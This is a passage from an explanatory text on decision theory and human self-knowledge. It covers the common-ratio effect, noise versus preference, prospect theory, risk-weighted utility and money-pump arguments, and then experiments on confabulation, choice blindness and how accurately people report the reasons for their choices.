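Suppose Dora's preferences fit the axioms, and her utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $3,000 and 1.15 for $4,000. The sure $3,000 is then worth 1 to her and the 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.92, a gap of 0.08. In the scaled-down pair, the 25% chance of $3,000 is worth 0.25 and the 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.23, a gap of 0.02. She prefers the $3,000 option both times, but by a much smaller margin the second time.

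Dora may also misjudge the gap between two options. If her error in each comparison is random and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, she will pick the sure $3,000 about 84% of the time, but the 25% chance of $3,000 only about 60% of the time. If her errors are also independent, she will make the common-ratio pair of choices 34% of the time and the reverse pair 10% of the time. An experimenter who tested a hundred people like Dora would probably see a clear common-ratio effect, even though none of them prefers the risky option in either pair.

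Dora still picks the $3,000 option more often than not in both pairs, whereas most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants switched. A mixed population can also produce a switch in the majority choice. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues argue in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024) that for this reason we can learn little about people's underlying preferences from the existing experiments. In an appendix to a 2022 draft, they describe a population in which two thirds of people prefer the safer option in both pairs and one third prefer the riskier option in both. Say the riskier types never err, and the safer types err only in the scaled-down pair, where they choose at random. Two thirds of the population will then choose the sure sum in the first pair and two thirds will choose the riskier option in the scaled-down pair, so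 the majority choice switches even though everyone's preferences fit the axioms.

To avoid the problem, McGranaghan and colleagues asked 900 online participants for valuations as well as choices. For example, participants stated what sure sum would be exactly as good as an 80% chance of $30, and what prize, at a 20% chance, would be exactly as good as a 16% chance of $30. A VNM-rational agent gives the same answer to both questions, because the probabilities in the second are one-fifth of those in the first. Someone with a real common-ratio preference gives a higher answer to the second. Random errors push some answers up and others down, but under certain assumptions they cancel out on average.

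For those odds, the average answers were $19.54 and $20.55. Across the 15 combinations of odds in the draft's appendix, the gap ranged from −$2.05 to $1.00, and 12 of the 15 gaps were in the reverse direction. McGranaghan and colleagues also fitted prospect theory, the best-known rival to expected utility, to the same participants' answers to the first kind of question. The fitted theory implied gaps of $3.15 to $8.63.

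The same people then made ordinary choices, and the pattern depended on the size of the sure sum. With the odds above and a sure $8, 9% of participants made the common-ratio pair of choices and 13% made the reverse pair. With a sure $20, the figures were 39% and 15%. Each version had fewer than 80 participants. Noise would produce roughly this pattern. When the safer option is clearly better, people rarely reject it by mistake in the first choice but often do in the second, which gives the common-ratio pair, and when it is clearly worse, errors more often give the reverse pair.

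### Why noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation

The argument depends on Dora's errors applying to whole lotteries. Suppose instead that her taste for money varies, so that she values $4,000 more on some days than on others. Her utilities on any given day rank both pairs the same way, because the second pair is just the first with the chances of winning divided by four. This kind of variation therefore cannot make her more likely to choose the riskier option in one pair than in the other. In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) favour this model of randomness, partly because a person who fits it obeys the axioms at every moment, whereas Dora, once we count her errors, almost never does.

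They also propose a stricter test that works for people like Dora. It counts a common-ratio effect only if more than half of the choices are for the sure sum when it is offered and more than half are for the long shot when it isn't. Of the 143 designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected, 41% pass this test and 7% pass the equivalent test for the reverse effect. In the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, 10% pass each test.

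The mixed population described above would pass the strict test too, so passing it doesn't rule out noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that if we allow any mixture of types and errors, choice data can hardly ever count against expected utility theory. They simulated 10,000 experiments on people who follow prospect theory. A test with this much leeway rejected expected utility in only 3 of them, while the strict test rejected it in 9,727. This is a good reason not to treat a failure to reject the theory as support for it, but it doesn't show that real populations lack the mixture described above.

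Testing each person many times avoids the problem of mixed populations. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024) gave 115 students in Zurich 18 pairs of lotteries, 11 times each, and timed every choice. People tend to choose more slowly when two options are close in value, so response times help show how strong a preference is. Suppose that, within any time limit, a student chose the first lottery more often than the second across her 11 trials. Then every model in a very wide class that fits her choices and response times implies that she prefers the first lottery. This condition identified the student's preference in almost 90% of cases. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that both the common-ratio effect and the Allais paradox often appear in the preferences identified this way.

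Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people who choose the safer of two bets often put a higher price on the long shot, so asking for a price may itself bias measurements of what people prefer.

The most useful evidence comes from *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), which reports a larger experiment with 2,102 participants. Participants' valuations showed both classic effects when the odds were close to those in the famous examples. With other odds, the common-ratio effect was modest and the Allais pattern often reversed. Many participants also preferred a mixture of two options to either option alone, which independence rules out. For instance, someone might prefer a sure $27 to a 90% chance of $35, yet like a lottery with a 90% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35 better than either.

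McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in valuations comes from differences in preferences and the rest from noise. The most common combination of patterns accounted for only 15% of observations. The researchers had argued that noise could explain apparent violations of expected utility theory, but they still found systematic violations using a method they designed to filter out noise. These violations do not fit the leading alternatives to the theory either.

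### Are the options too hard to evaluate?

People typically value a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average payout of $2.50, and a 90% chance at less than its average of $22.50. The standard explanation is that they have an unusual attitude to risk. But they may instead find it hard to work out what a lottery is worth, and so give an answer too close to the middle.

The economist Ryan Oprea tested this in 2024 by removing the risk. Each of his lotteries was a set of 100 boxes, some with money in them, and the participant received the contents of one box drawn at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea called a mirror, she received the average amount per box. If 10 boxes hold $25 and 90 are empty, the mirror pays exactly $2.50. Attitudes to risk should not affect the mirror's value, but working it out takes the same kind of effort as evaluating the lottery.

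Participants made much the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries, overvaluing those with few full boxes and undervaluing those with many. Those who did this most with mirrors also tended to do it most with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour prospect theory describes may come from the difficulty of evaluating lotteries rather than from a taste for or against risk.

In a comment on the study, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues argued that many participants had confused the two tasks. Three quarters of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the typical valuation of a mirror was correct, but valuations of lotteries still followed the familiar pattern. So some people seem able to do the arithmetic and still treat risk as prospect theory describes.

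The comment is weaker evidence about everyone else. People who get every comprehension question right are probably better than average at complicated tasks, so we would expect them to make fewer errors with mirrors even if Oprea is right about the majority. Other evidence also points to difficulty. Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider found in 2024 that when people see sample draws from a lottery whose odds they already know, they stop treating likely and unlikely prizes as closer in probability than they are. The samples contain no new information, so they should not change a settled attitude to the stated odds.

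### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory combines two departures from expected utility. The first is that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually their current position, and not their total wealth. A common version of the value function is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

With α below 1, each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the last. With λ above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The disease example from the previous section shows the effect of the reference point. The curve makes people cautious when the outcomes are described as lives saved, which are gains, and willing to gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths, which are losses.

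The second departure is that people replace each probability p with a decision weight w(p). Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ).

A chance p of winning x, and otherwise nothing, is worth w(p)v(x). If γ is 1, w(p) = p. For lower values in the range researchers usually estimate, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little.

We can illustrate how the theory accounts for the common-ratio effect with Tversky and Kahneman's own estimates, α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61. If we set the value of $3,000 at 1, the value of $4,000 is (4/3)^0.88, or about 1.29. The probability weights are w(0.8) = 0.61, w(0.25) = 0.29 and w(0.2) = 0.26.

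| Option | Weight × value | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | 1 × 1 | 1.00 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.61 × 1.29 | 0.78 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.29 × 1 | 0.29 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.26 × 1.29 | 0.34 |

The sure sum is preferred in the first comparison and the longer shot in the second, because a drop from certainty to 80% reduces the weight a lot, whereas a drop from 25% to 20% reduces it very little.

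*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates of these parameters from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. The average results support the general shape of both curves. Sensitivity to differences in probability averaged 0.68, where 1 means that people respond fully, and Imai and colleagues estimate a more than 99% chance that a new study would find a figure below 1.

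The sizes of the parameters are much less predictable. Imai and colleagues could explain only about a fifth of the variation between studies in how people weight probabilities, even after accounting for details such as the country, the incentives and the type of participant. The method of questioning was the best single predictor of the estimates. For example, researchers who present a list of choices between a lottery and various sure sums tend to find less curvature in the value of money than those who ask for one choice at a time. The studies may also differ in other ways, so the method may not be the cause. Still, a parameter estimated with one method is a poor guide to what people will do when asked in another way, which is a problem if the parameter is supposed to measure a lasting preference.

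### Theories that defend the Allais choices

Applying the weights above to each probability separately gives two 20% chances a combined weight of 0.52, but a single 40% chance a weight of only 0.37. Someone who followed the formula would prefer a lottery with a 20% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of $99 to one with a 40% chance of $100, even though the second is better for anyone who likes money.

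The economist John Quiggin solved this problem in 1982 with what became known as rank-dependent utility. The idea is to rank the outcomes from worst to best and to weight the chance of doing *at least* this well. For three outcomes, a lottery is worth

u(x₁) + r(q₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(q₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)],

where x₁ is the worst outcome, q₂ is the chance of getting x₂ or better, and q₃ is the chance of getting x₃. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. If r(q) = q, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman adopted the same approach in their 1992 version of prospect theory.

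In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak takes a formula of the same form as Quiggin's, which he used to describe how people choose, and defends it as an account of how they may rationally choose. She calls it risk-weighted expected utility. On her view, the function r reflects how much a person cares about what happens if things go well compared with what happens if they go badly, not a mistake about probabilities. She holds that rational people can differ in this, as they can in their tastes.

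Suppose a cautious person has r(q) = q² and assigns utilities of 0 to nothing, 1 to 100 million francs and 2 to 500 million. In Allais's first choice, the sure 100 million is worth 1 to her. The alternative offers a 99% chance of at least 100 million, including a 10% chance of 500 million, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, and she chooses the sure sum. In the second choice, an 11% chance of 100 million is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and a 10% chance of 500 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so she chooses the chance of 500 million. She makes the Allais choices while applying her own standard correctly.

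Buchak argues that people can reasonably care about features of a whole gamble, such as how bad its worst outcome is. For example, they may object more to an added 1% chance of winning nothing when it takes away a guaranteed fortune than when 89 of the 100 tickets already pay nothing and no fortune was guaranteed. Independence rules this out because it requires them to judge each part of a lottery without regard to the other parts.

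This defence covers only some of the observed violations. The theory forbids dominated choices, such as buying points in the more expensive of two equally likely accounts. Dembo and colleagues found that most people's departures from expected utility came largely from such choices. The theory also does not justify choosing differently when the wording changes.

### Do people accept the axioms on reflection?

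If people violate independence by mistake, they should want to correct themselves once they see the problem. The statistician Leonard Savage corrected himself after Allais gave him a version of the paradox at a conference in Paris in 1952. Savage's first choices violated the sure-thing principle, a rule of his own theory that is closely related to independence. Under this principle, if two options have the same result in some event, that event should make no difference to the choice between them. After thinking it over, Savage changed his choices and concluded that he had made an error. Allais maintained that the original choices needed no correction.

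Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) asked 29 people to make a pair of Allais-type choices. Those who followed the sure-thing principle then read Allais's case for breaking it, and those who broke it read Savage's case for following it. When they chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. But the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the experiment with 147 people and real money. About 41% of participants broke the principle both before and after reading the arguments, although many individuals changed their minds. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 switched to following it, and of the 87 who had followed it, 33 switched to breaking it. The violations were at first split fairly evenly between the Allais choices and the reverse pair, but after the arguments 50 people made the Allais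 choices and only 11 made the reverse pair. Some of the switching may be noise, but noise alone would not produce such a lopsided result.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about the axiom. They first asked people which general rules they wanted to apply to their own choices, with real money depending on the answer, and 83% wanted to follow the sure-thing principle. In the lottery choices that followed, 75% of those people broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed the people who had broken it each conflict between rule and choice, and let them revise either. Of this group, 34% changed their choices to fit the rule and 16% gave up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as evidence that most violations are errors, though about half of the group did neither.

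The two designs measure different things. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants considered the rule in the abstract, and nobody argued against it. People can easily approve of a general principle without noticing that it conflicts with a choice they are about to make. In the Osnabrück experiment, the arguments were about the specific lotteries participants faced, so participants could see more clearly what following the principle would involve. However, people may go along with an argument just because an experimenter presented it. This is less of a concern when the conflict is between two of a person's own decisions.

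Unlike Nielsen and Rehbeck, the Osnabrück researchers also gave everyone who had followed the principle an argument for breaking it, which accounts for much of the difference in results. Among people who had broken the principle, 53% switched to following it in Osnabrück, a higher rate than Nielsen and Rehbeck found. The overall rate of violation stayed the same because Allais's argument persuaded about as many people as Savage's. It seems that many people find both the sure-thing principle and the reasons for breaking it attractive, so their answer depends on which they have just been thinking about.

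### Money pumps

Popular approval of the axioms doesn't settle whether rationality requires them. Their defenders usually argue that a person who violates them can be made to lose money. For example, the diner with circular preferences likes Thai food better than pizza, pizza better than burgers and burgers better than Thai food. She has $10 and a burger voucher, and would pay $1 for any swap to a meal she prefers.

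1. A trader offers her a pizza voucher for the burger voucher and $1. She accepts and has $9.
2. He offers her a Thai voucher for the pizza voucher and $1. She accepts and has $8.
3. He offers her a burger voucher for the Thai voucher and $1. She accepts and has $7.

She is back where she started but $3 poorer, and nothing in her preferences stops the trader from going round again.

Planning ahead would protect her from this trader. Suppose she knows he will make these three offers and leave as soon as she refuses one. At the second offer, she can predict that if she takes the Thai voucher, she will later swap it for a burger. She is therefore choosing between a pizza with $9 and a burger with $7, and she prefers the pizza. So she accepts the first offer, refuses the second and loses nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructs other series of offers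 that work even against people who plan ahead. These rely on assumptions about how a rational person predicts and responds to her own later choices.

The argument for independence needs more assumptions. Suppose a woman with the common-ratio preferences holds a ticket with a 25% chance of winning $3,000. She prefers a 20% chance of $4,000, so before the draw she pays $10 to change the prize to an 80% chance of $4,000. If she wins the draw, she prefers a sure $3,000 to that 80% chance, so she pays another $10 to switch back. She ends up with $2,980 if she wins the draw and loses $10 if she doesn't, whereas without the two trades she would have had $3,000 or nothing.

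Her preference for the sure sum has not changed, but before the draw she would probably have ended up with nothing whatever she chose, and now she can guarantee herself $3,000. The trader profits only if she makes the second choice without regard to the first. If she is instead what philosophers call a resolute chooser, she makes the best plan at the outset and sticks to it, so she pays for the first exchange, refuses the second and gets the gamble she wanted. Or she might refuse the first exchange because she foresees that she would switch back, in which case she keeps her money but forgoes a lottery she prefers.

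To rule out the resolute response, Gustafsson needs a premise he calls decision-tree separability. Under this premise, what it is rational to do at a given point depends only on what can still happen from there, not on earlier plans or on risks the agent has already escaped. Many people will find this plausible, since it seems odd to turn down $3,000 because of a draw that is already over. But anyone who agrees with Buchak that how much one possible outcome of a gamble matters can depend on the others has a reason to reject it. The money pump does not by itself refute such a person, but it does show she must accept that she should sometimes stick to a plan she would not choose afresh.

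### Is coherence a good test of decisions?

Some psychologists doubt that consistency matters nearly as much as the money-pump argument suggests. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) argue that we should judge decisions by how well they work, using measures such as health, wealth and accuracy. In one of their examples, someone who gives a 99% probability to the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% to the claim that it does, is coherent. Someone who gives 99.9% to the claim that HIV causes AIDS, and 1% to the claim that it does not, is incoherent because the figures add up to more than 100%, but she is much more likely to take the drugs that would save her life.

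Defenders of the axioms can accept this example, because they never claimed that consistency is enough for a good decision. The disagreement is over whether inconsistency does harm in itself. Arkes and colleagues searched the literature for evidence that people with circular preferences become money pumps. They found 107 articles but no case of a person being repeatedly exploited in this way.

They also looked at preference reversals between choosing and pricing. Suppose someone chooses a safe bet over a long shot, but values the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. A trader can sell her the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet she prefers, and buy that back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer and with no bet. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether such reversals cost people money. In one, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that a third of participants reversed their preferences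 at first. After three rounds of trades like these the rate had halved, and after nine it was below 5%.

Arkes and colleagues infer that incoherence causes only small losses, because people soon learn to avoid them. But these participants avoided the losses by becoming more consistent, as a defender of the axioms would have advised. A trader also pointed out their inconsistency round after round, and most decisions about pensions, careers or medical treatment come with no such feedback. If inconsistency helps to explain the wealth gap that Choi and colleagues found between Dutch households, some people are losing money without noticing.

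## How accurately do people report why they acted?

The obvious way to find out why someone made an odd pair of choices is to ask her. If she says she turned down a favourable gamble because she wanted certainty, an economist who believes her could add certainty to the list of things she values. But her answer is useful only if she knows her own motive. If she doesn't, she may misreport it without meaning to deceive anyone. Psychologists call a sincere but made-up explanation of one's own action a confabulation.

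Early experimental psychologists used introspection as a research method but had largely given it up by the 1920s, partly because nobody else can check what a person observes in her own mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Introspection*, distrust of the method lasted well into the era of cognitive psychology and was most famously expressed in a paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson.

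### Stockings and detergents

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which interviewers asked passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The 52 participants preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When they asked directly whether position had affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

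In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". One pair, "ocean–moon", was meant to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such cues, learning the word pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

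The detergent result is weaker than it looks. If 10% of students would have said "Tide" without the cue, then about half of those who said it after the cue would have said it anyway, and for them "my mother uses it" may have been the right explanation. Nisbett and Wilson grant that the cue may have been only one of several causes, so students could be right to name another as more important.

People can also get cause and effect the wrong way round. For *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson filmed a college teacher with a European accent giving two interviews, one warm and one cold. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing. Those who saw the cold version found them irritating, and said that these features had made them dislike him. But his looks and accent were the same in both films, so their dislike of him had presumably affected how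 they saw his features.

### Do people infer their reasons from common theories?

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by considering what would plausibly lead someone to act that way, not by observing their own mental processes. They take the answer from theories they share with the rest of their culture. A guest who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may only have asked herself why people enjoy parties. This method often gives the right answer. If a stranger walks up to a man and hits him, the man will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger, but so would anyone who heard the story.

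The theory therefore predicts that outsiders will explain a person's behaviour about as well as she does. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job application from a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant in four ways and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. A separate group of observers, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect them. In this table of correlations, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

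| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |

Participants were accurate only about their ratings of intelligence, for which there is a clear cultural theory of what should matter, and observers were just as accurate on that rating (0.98).

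These figures are weak evidence of what any one person knew. Each correlation covers only five details, so one misjudged detail can change it a lot. The correlations also compare average reports with average effects. Suppose good looks sway Ann but not Beth, and each correctly reports her own case. The average of their answers doesn't show that each woman knew how looks affected her.

### Choice blindness

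The stocking experiment reveals the effect of position only in the group's choices, so it can't show that a particular shopper's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons behind the choice. On three of the 15 trials, he used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph instead.

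In the analysis of 118 people and 354 switched photographs, participants noticed 46 of the switches (13%) at the time. The total rises to at most 26% if it includes every switch that people claimed to have spotted when questioned afterwards. Even people who had unlimited time and chose between the less similar faces noticed no more than 27% of the switches at the time.

Most participants then defended a choice they had not made. Some cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman, so it cannot have been their motive. Others praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding, so they must have been remembering the original face. Many answers, such as that she had a nice face, would have suited either woman. Independent raters found the explanations of switched choices as detailed, emotional and confident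 as the explanations of real ones. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed such a switch.

True and false explanations sound alike, so a listener cannot tell them apart, but some of the explanations people give may still be true. The result therefore does not establish the radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which confabulation is the norm and truthful reports are the exception. The participants had also been given false information about what they had chosen. Someone who trusts the experimenter and looks for reasons to like the face in her hand is making a reasonable inference from the false premise that she chose it, whereas in ordinary life people are usually right about what they chose.

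*People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) cites studies that extend the effect from faces to economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgements. Its full title links confident confabulation to decisions that rest on weak internal grounds. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people miss the switch even when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure. However, Johansson and colleagues have "no doubt" that most participants would have spotted the switches if the task had been to look for them.

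### Split-brain patients

The most dramatic confabulations come from a few people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. After this operation, a picture shown briefly on the left reaches only the right hemisphere, and one shown on the right reaches only the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people.

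Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe one such patient, P.S., in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed him a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, but the hemisphere that controlled his speech had no information about the snow. When they asked why he had picked these pictures, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

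Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that makes sense of a person's actions after the fact. The case of P.S. shows that someone can give a fluent and apparently sincere explanation with no access to the real cause, but a few patients can't show how often this happens in intact brains. An intact corpus callosum would have carried the information that P.S. lacked, and years of epilepsy may have changed how these patients' brains were organised before surgery. Healthy people also seldom face anything like P.S.'s task. He could see his left hand pointing at a shovel and had to explain it, but the experimenters had hidden the cause from half his brain.

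### Which verbal reports are valid?

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report the information they are attending to, or were attending to a moment ago, because it is still in short-term memory. A person who thinks aloud while solving a puzzle can therefore give a usable record of her thoughts. Her reports become unreliable when she never attended to the information, has had time to forget it, or is asked for something other than what she was thinking. "Why did you do that?" is often a question of this last kind, because she may answer it by constructing a theory of her behaviour.

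By these standards, many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments were bad. A shopper who never thought about the order of the stockings had no such thought to report. She also saw only one arrangement, so she could not have observed an effect that the researchers could detect only by comparing the choices of dozens of people. However, this defence applies only to a narrow class of reports. When economists, friends and courts want to know someone's motives, they usually ask why, and Ericsson and Simon give little reason to trust the answers.

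Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), go further and question whether the stocking experiment found any unconscious influence. They set four requirements for a test of awareness:

- It should be reliable, so that embarrassment or a wish to please the experimenter does not distort the answers.
- It should be relevant, asking only about information that bears on the decision.
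- It should be immediate, taking place during the choice or as soon as possible afterwards.
- It should be sensitive, giving people the same cues when they report as when they chose.

Newell and Shanks argue that the stocking experiment fails the test of relevance, an objection that Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller first made in 1978. Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and follows the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer this pair". Because all four pairs are identical, she ends up with the one on the far right. Her rule concerns quality, and position only determines the order in which she looks. She is therefore right to say that she chose on quality and didn't care about position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously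 influenced that choice.

Nobody has shown that the shoppers used this rule, but the experiment can't rule it out because nobody asked them about it. The objection also highlights the difference between a cause and a motive. The position of the stockings affected the shopper's choice, but she probably never considered it, so she hasn't misreported her motive if she leaves it out. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), published in the journal *Philosophy*, similarly argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case rest on a mistake about what introspection is supposed to be about.

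Still, the shopper is wrong to believe that one of four identical pairs is better than the rest, and she doesn't realise that her choice depended on a rule for breaking ties. Anyone who used her explanation to predict what she would buy from a rearranged table would get it wrong.

A more practical objection to the choice blindness findings is that people could do better with help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the switching experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer helped the participant describe how she had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the switches. The researchers put the rate in the original protocol at about 20%. They agree that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but conclude that people can become aware of the process through "specific mental acts".

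Participants can detect a switch without knowing why they made their choice. To notice the wrong photograph, a participant only has to remember which face she picked, and a careful interview about the choice probably helps her remember it. Despite their impressive 80% detection rate, the guided participants may have been no better than the others at saying what had attracted them to the face they chose.

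### Comparing stated weights with fitted weights

A better test would compare each person's account with an independent measure of how she chose. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) did this for choices between options that differ in several respects. In the first two studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of hypothetical rental homes. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as its size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A third study used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

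The method relies on the fact that choices reveal how much weight a person gives to each attribute. Take just three attributes, each scored from 0 to 1, and suppose Clara's weights are 0.8 for size, 0.3 for the kitchen and 0.1 for quiet. To value a home, she multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

| | Size | Kitchen | Quiet | Value to Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.72 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.83 |
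| Home B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.32 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.62 |

Clara picks A. If her weights on size and kitchen were swapped, she would value A at 0.48 and B at 0.82, and would pick B. Each choice is therefore evidence against some sets of weights, and after 100 choices a computer can estimate the set that best fits them.

Afterwards, Clara says how much she cared about each attribute. Suppose her answers amount to weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. These correlate with her fitted weights at 0.84 and differ from them by 0.13 on average. Both figures are typical of the two studies of homes, in which Morris and colleagues found average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 and average differences of 0.13 and 0.12. For films, the average correlation was 0.57 and the average difference was 0.21.

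These correlations are high, although about half the participants in the studies of homes used only one attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. Without such participants, the average correlations were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. The results were similar when Morris and colleagues left out the attributes that participants said they had ignored.

Even with a correlation of 0.84, predictions can be wrong. With the weights Clara reports, Home A is worth 0.69 and Home B 0.70, so we would expect her to choose B, but she prefers A by a clear margin. Like the traveller who misstated his indifference point, she could seem inconsistent to an analyst who trusted her report.

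People were less accurate about their method than about their weights. About 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. The rest took one or more shortcuts: relying on a single attribute, giving every attribute they considered the same weight, or noting only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much. These shortcuts can be combined, so there were six possible methods. In the studies of homes, 35% and 36% of participants identified their method correctly, and in the study of films 47% did, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing.

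People can report accurately why they made their choices and still have inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone chooses whichever home is better on more attributes, which amounts to combining the second and third short cuts. Home A is the largest, followed by B and then C. B has the best kitchen, followed by C and then A. C is the quietest, followed by A and then B. She chooses A over B for its size and quiet, B over C for its size and kitchen, and C over A for its kitchen and quiet. These choices violate transitivity, even though she could describe exactly how she made them.

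### Do people know more than an observer would?

Nisbett and Wilson could reply that a table of nine attributes makes every influence obvious and plausible, and their theory predicts accurate reports in such cases. They proposed a stricter test, under which a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Newell and Shanks cite several later experiments in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could.

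Morris and colleagues ran the comparison on a larger scale. They matched about 200 observers with participants from the first study of homes and about 200 more with participants from the study of films. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for describing accurately how that person had chosen. The participants had received no bonus for accuracy but were still more accurate than the observers. For homes, the average correlation was 0.80 for participants and about 0.63 for observers. For films, it was 0.57 and about 0.32. Participants also identified their own method correctly more often than observers did.

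The observers' scores suggest that much of what people say about their choices could come from inference, as Nisbett and Wilson held. The remaining gap between people's accuracy and the observers' might come from introspection or from private background knowledge, which Nisbett and Wilson allowed for. For example, a woman may know from experience that she can't stand small flats. If such knowledge explained the gap, we would expect people with more experience of choosing homes or films to report more accurately, and observers to do better when they resembled the person they were describing. Neither was the case. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the likelier explanation but do not claim to have proved it.

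These results would have surprised most specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. On average, the scientists predicted that 36% of people would name the right method, which was almost exactly right.

Accuracy varied widely between participants, from almost perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues collected many measures that might explain this variation, including reasoning ability and questionnaires on self-reflection and insight, but none reliably predicted accuracy. This suggests that people who consider themselves introspective are no better at reporting why they made their choices.

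### Influences, delay and incentives

The experiments conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different influences. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes they had listed in front of the participants, and people reported these well. Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked about influences that nobody would offer as a reason, such as the order of the goods or a word pair learned earlier. Another such influence is the presence of other witnesses. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are more witnesses, which is known as the bystander effect, but participants denied that the other witnesses had affected them, however the question was phrased.

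The framing effect in the disease problem is probably another influence of this kind. Students who have read only one wording have no reason to mention it when asked why they chose a programme.

People also report plausible influences that had no effect. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. They rated the film no lower than other students did, but 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. With the cases above, this suggests that we should trust reports about considerations a person was clearly aware of, and be more cautious when an explanation is merely what anyone would expect.

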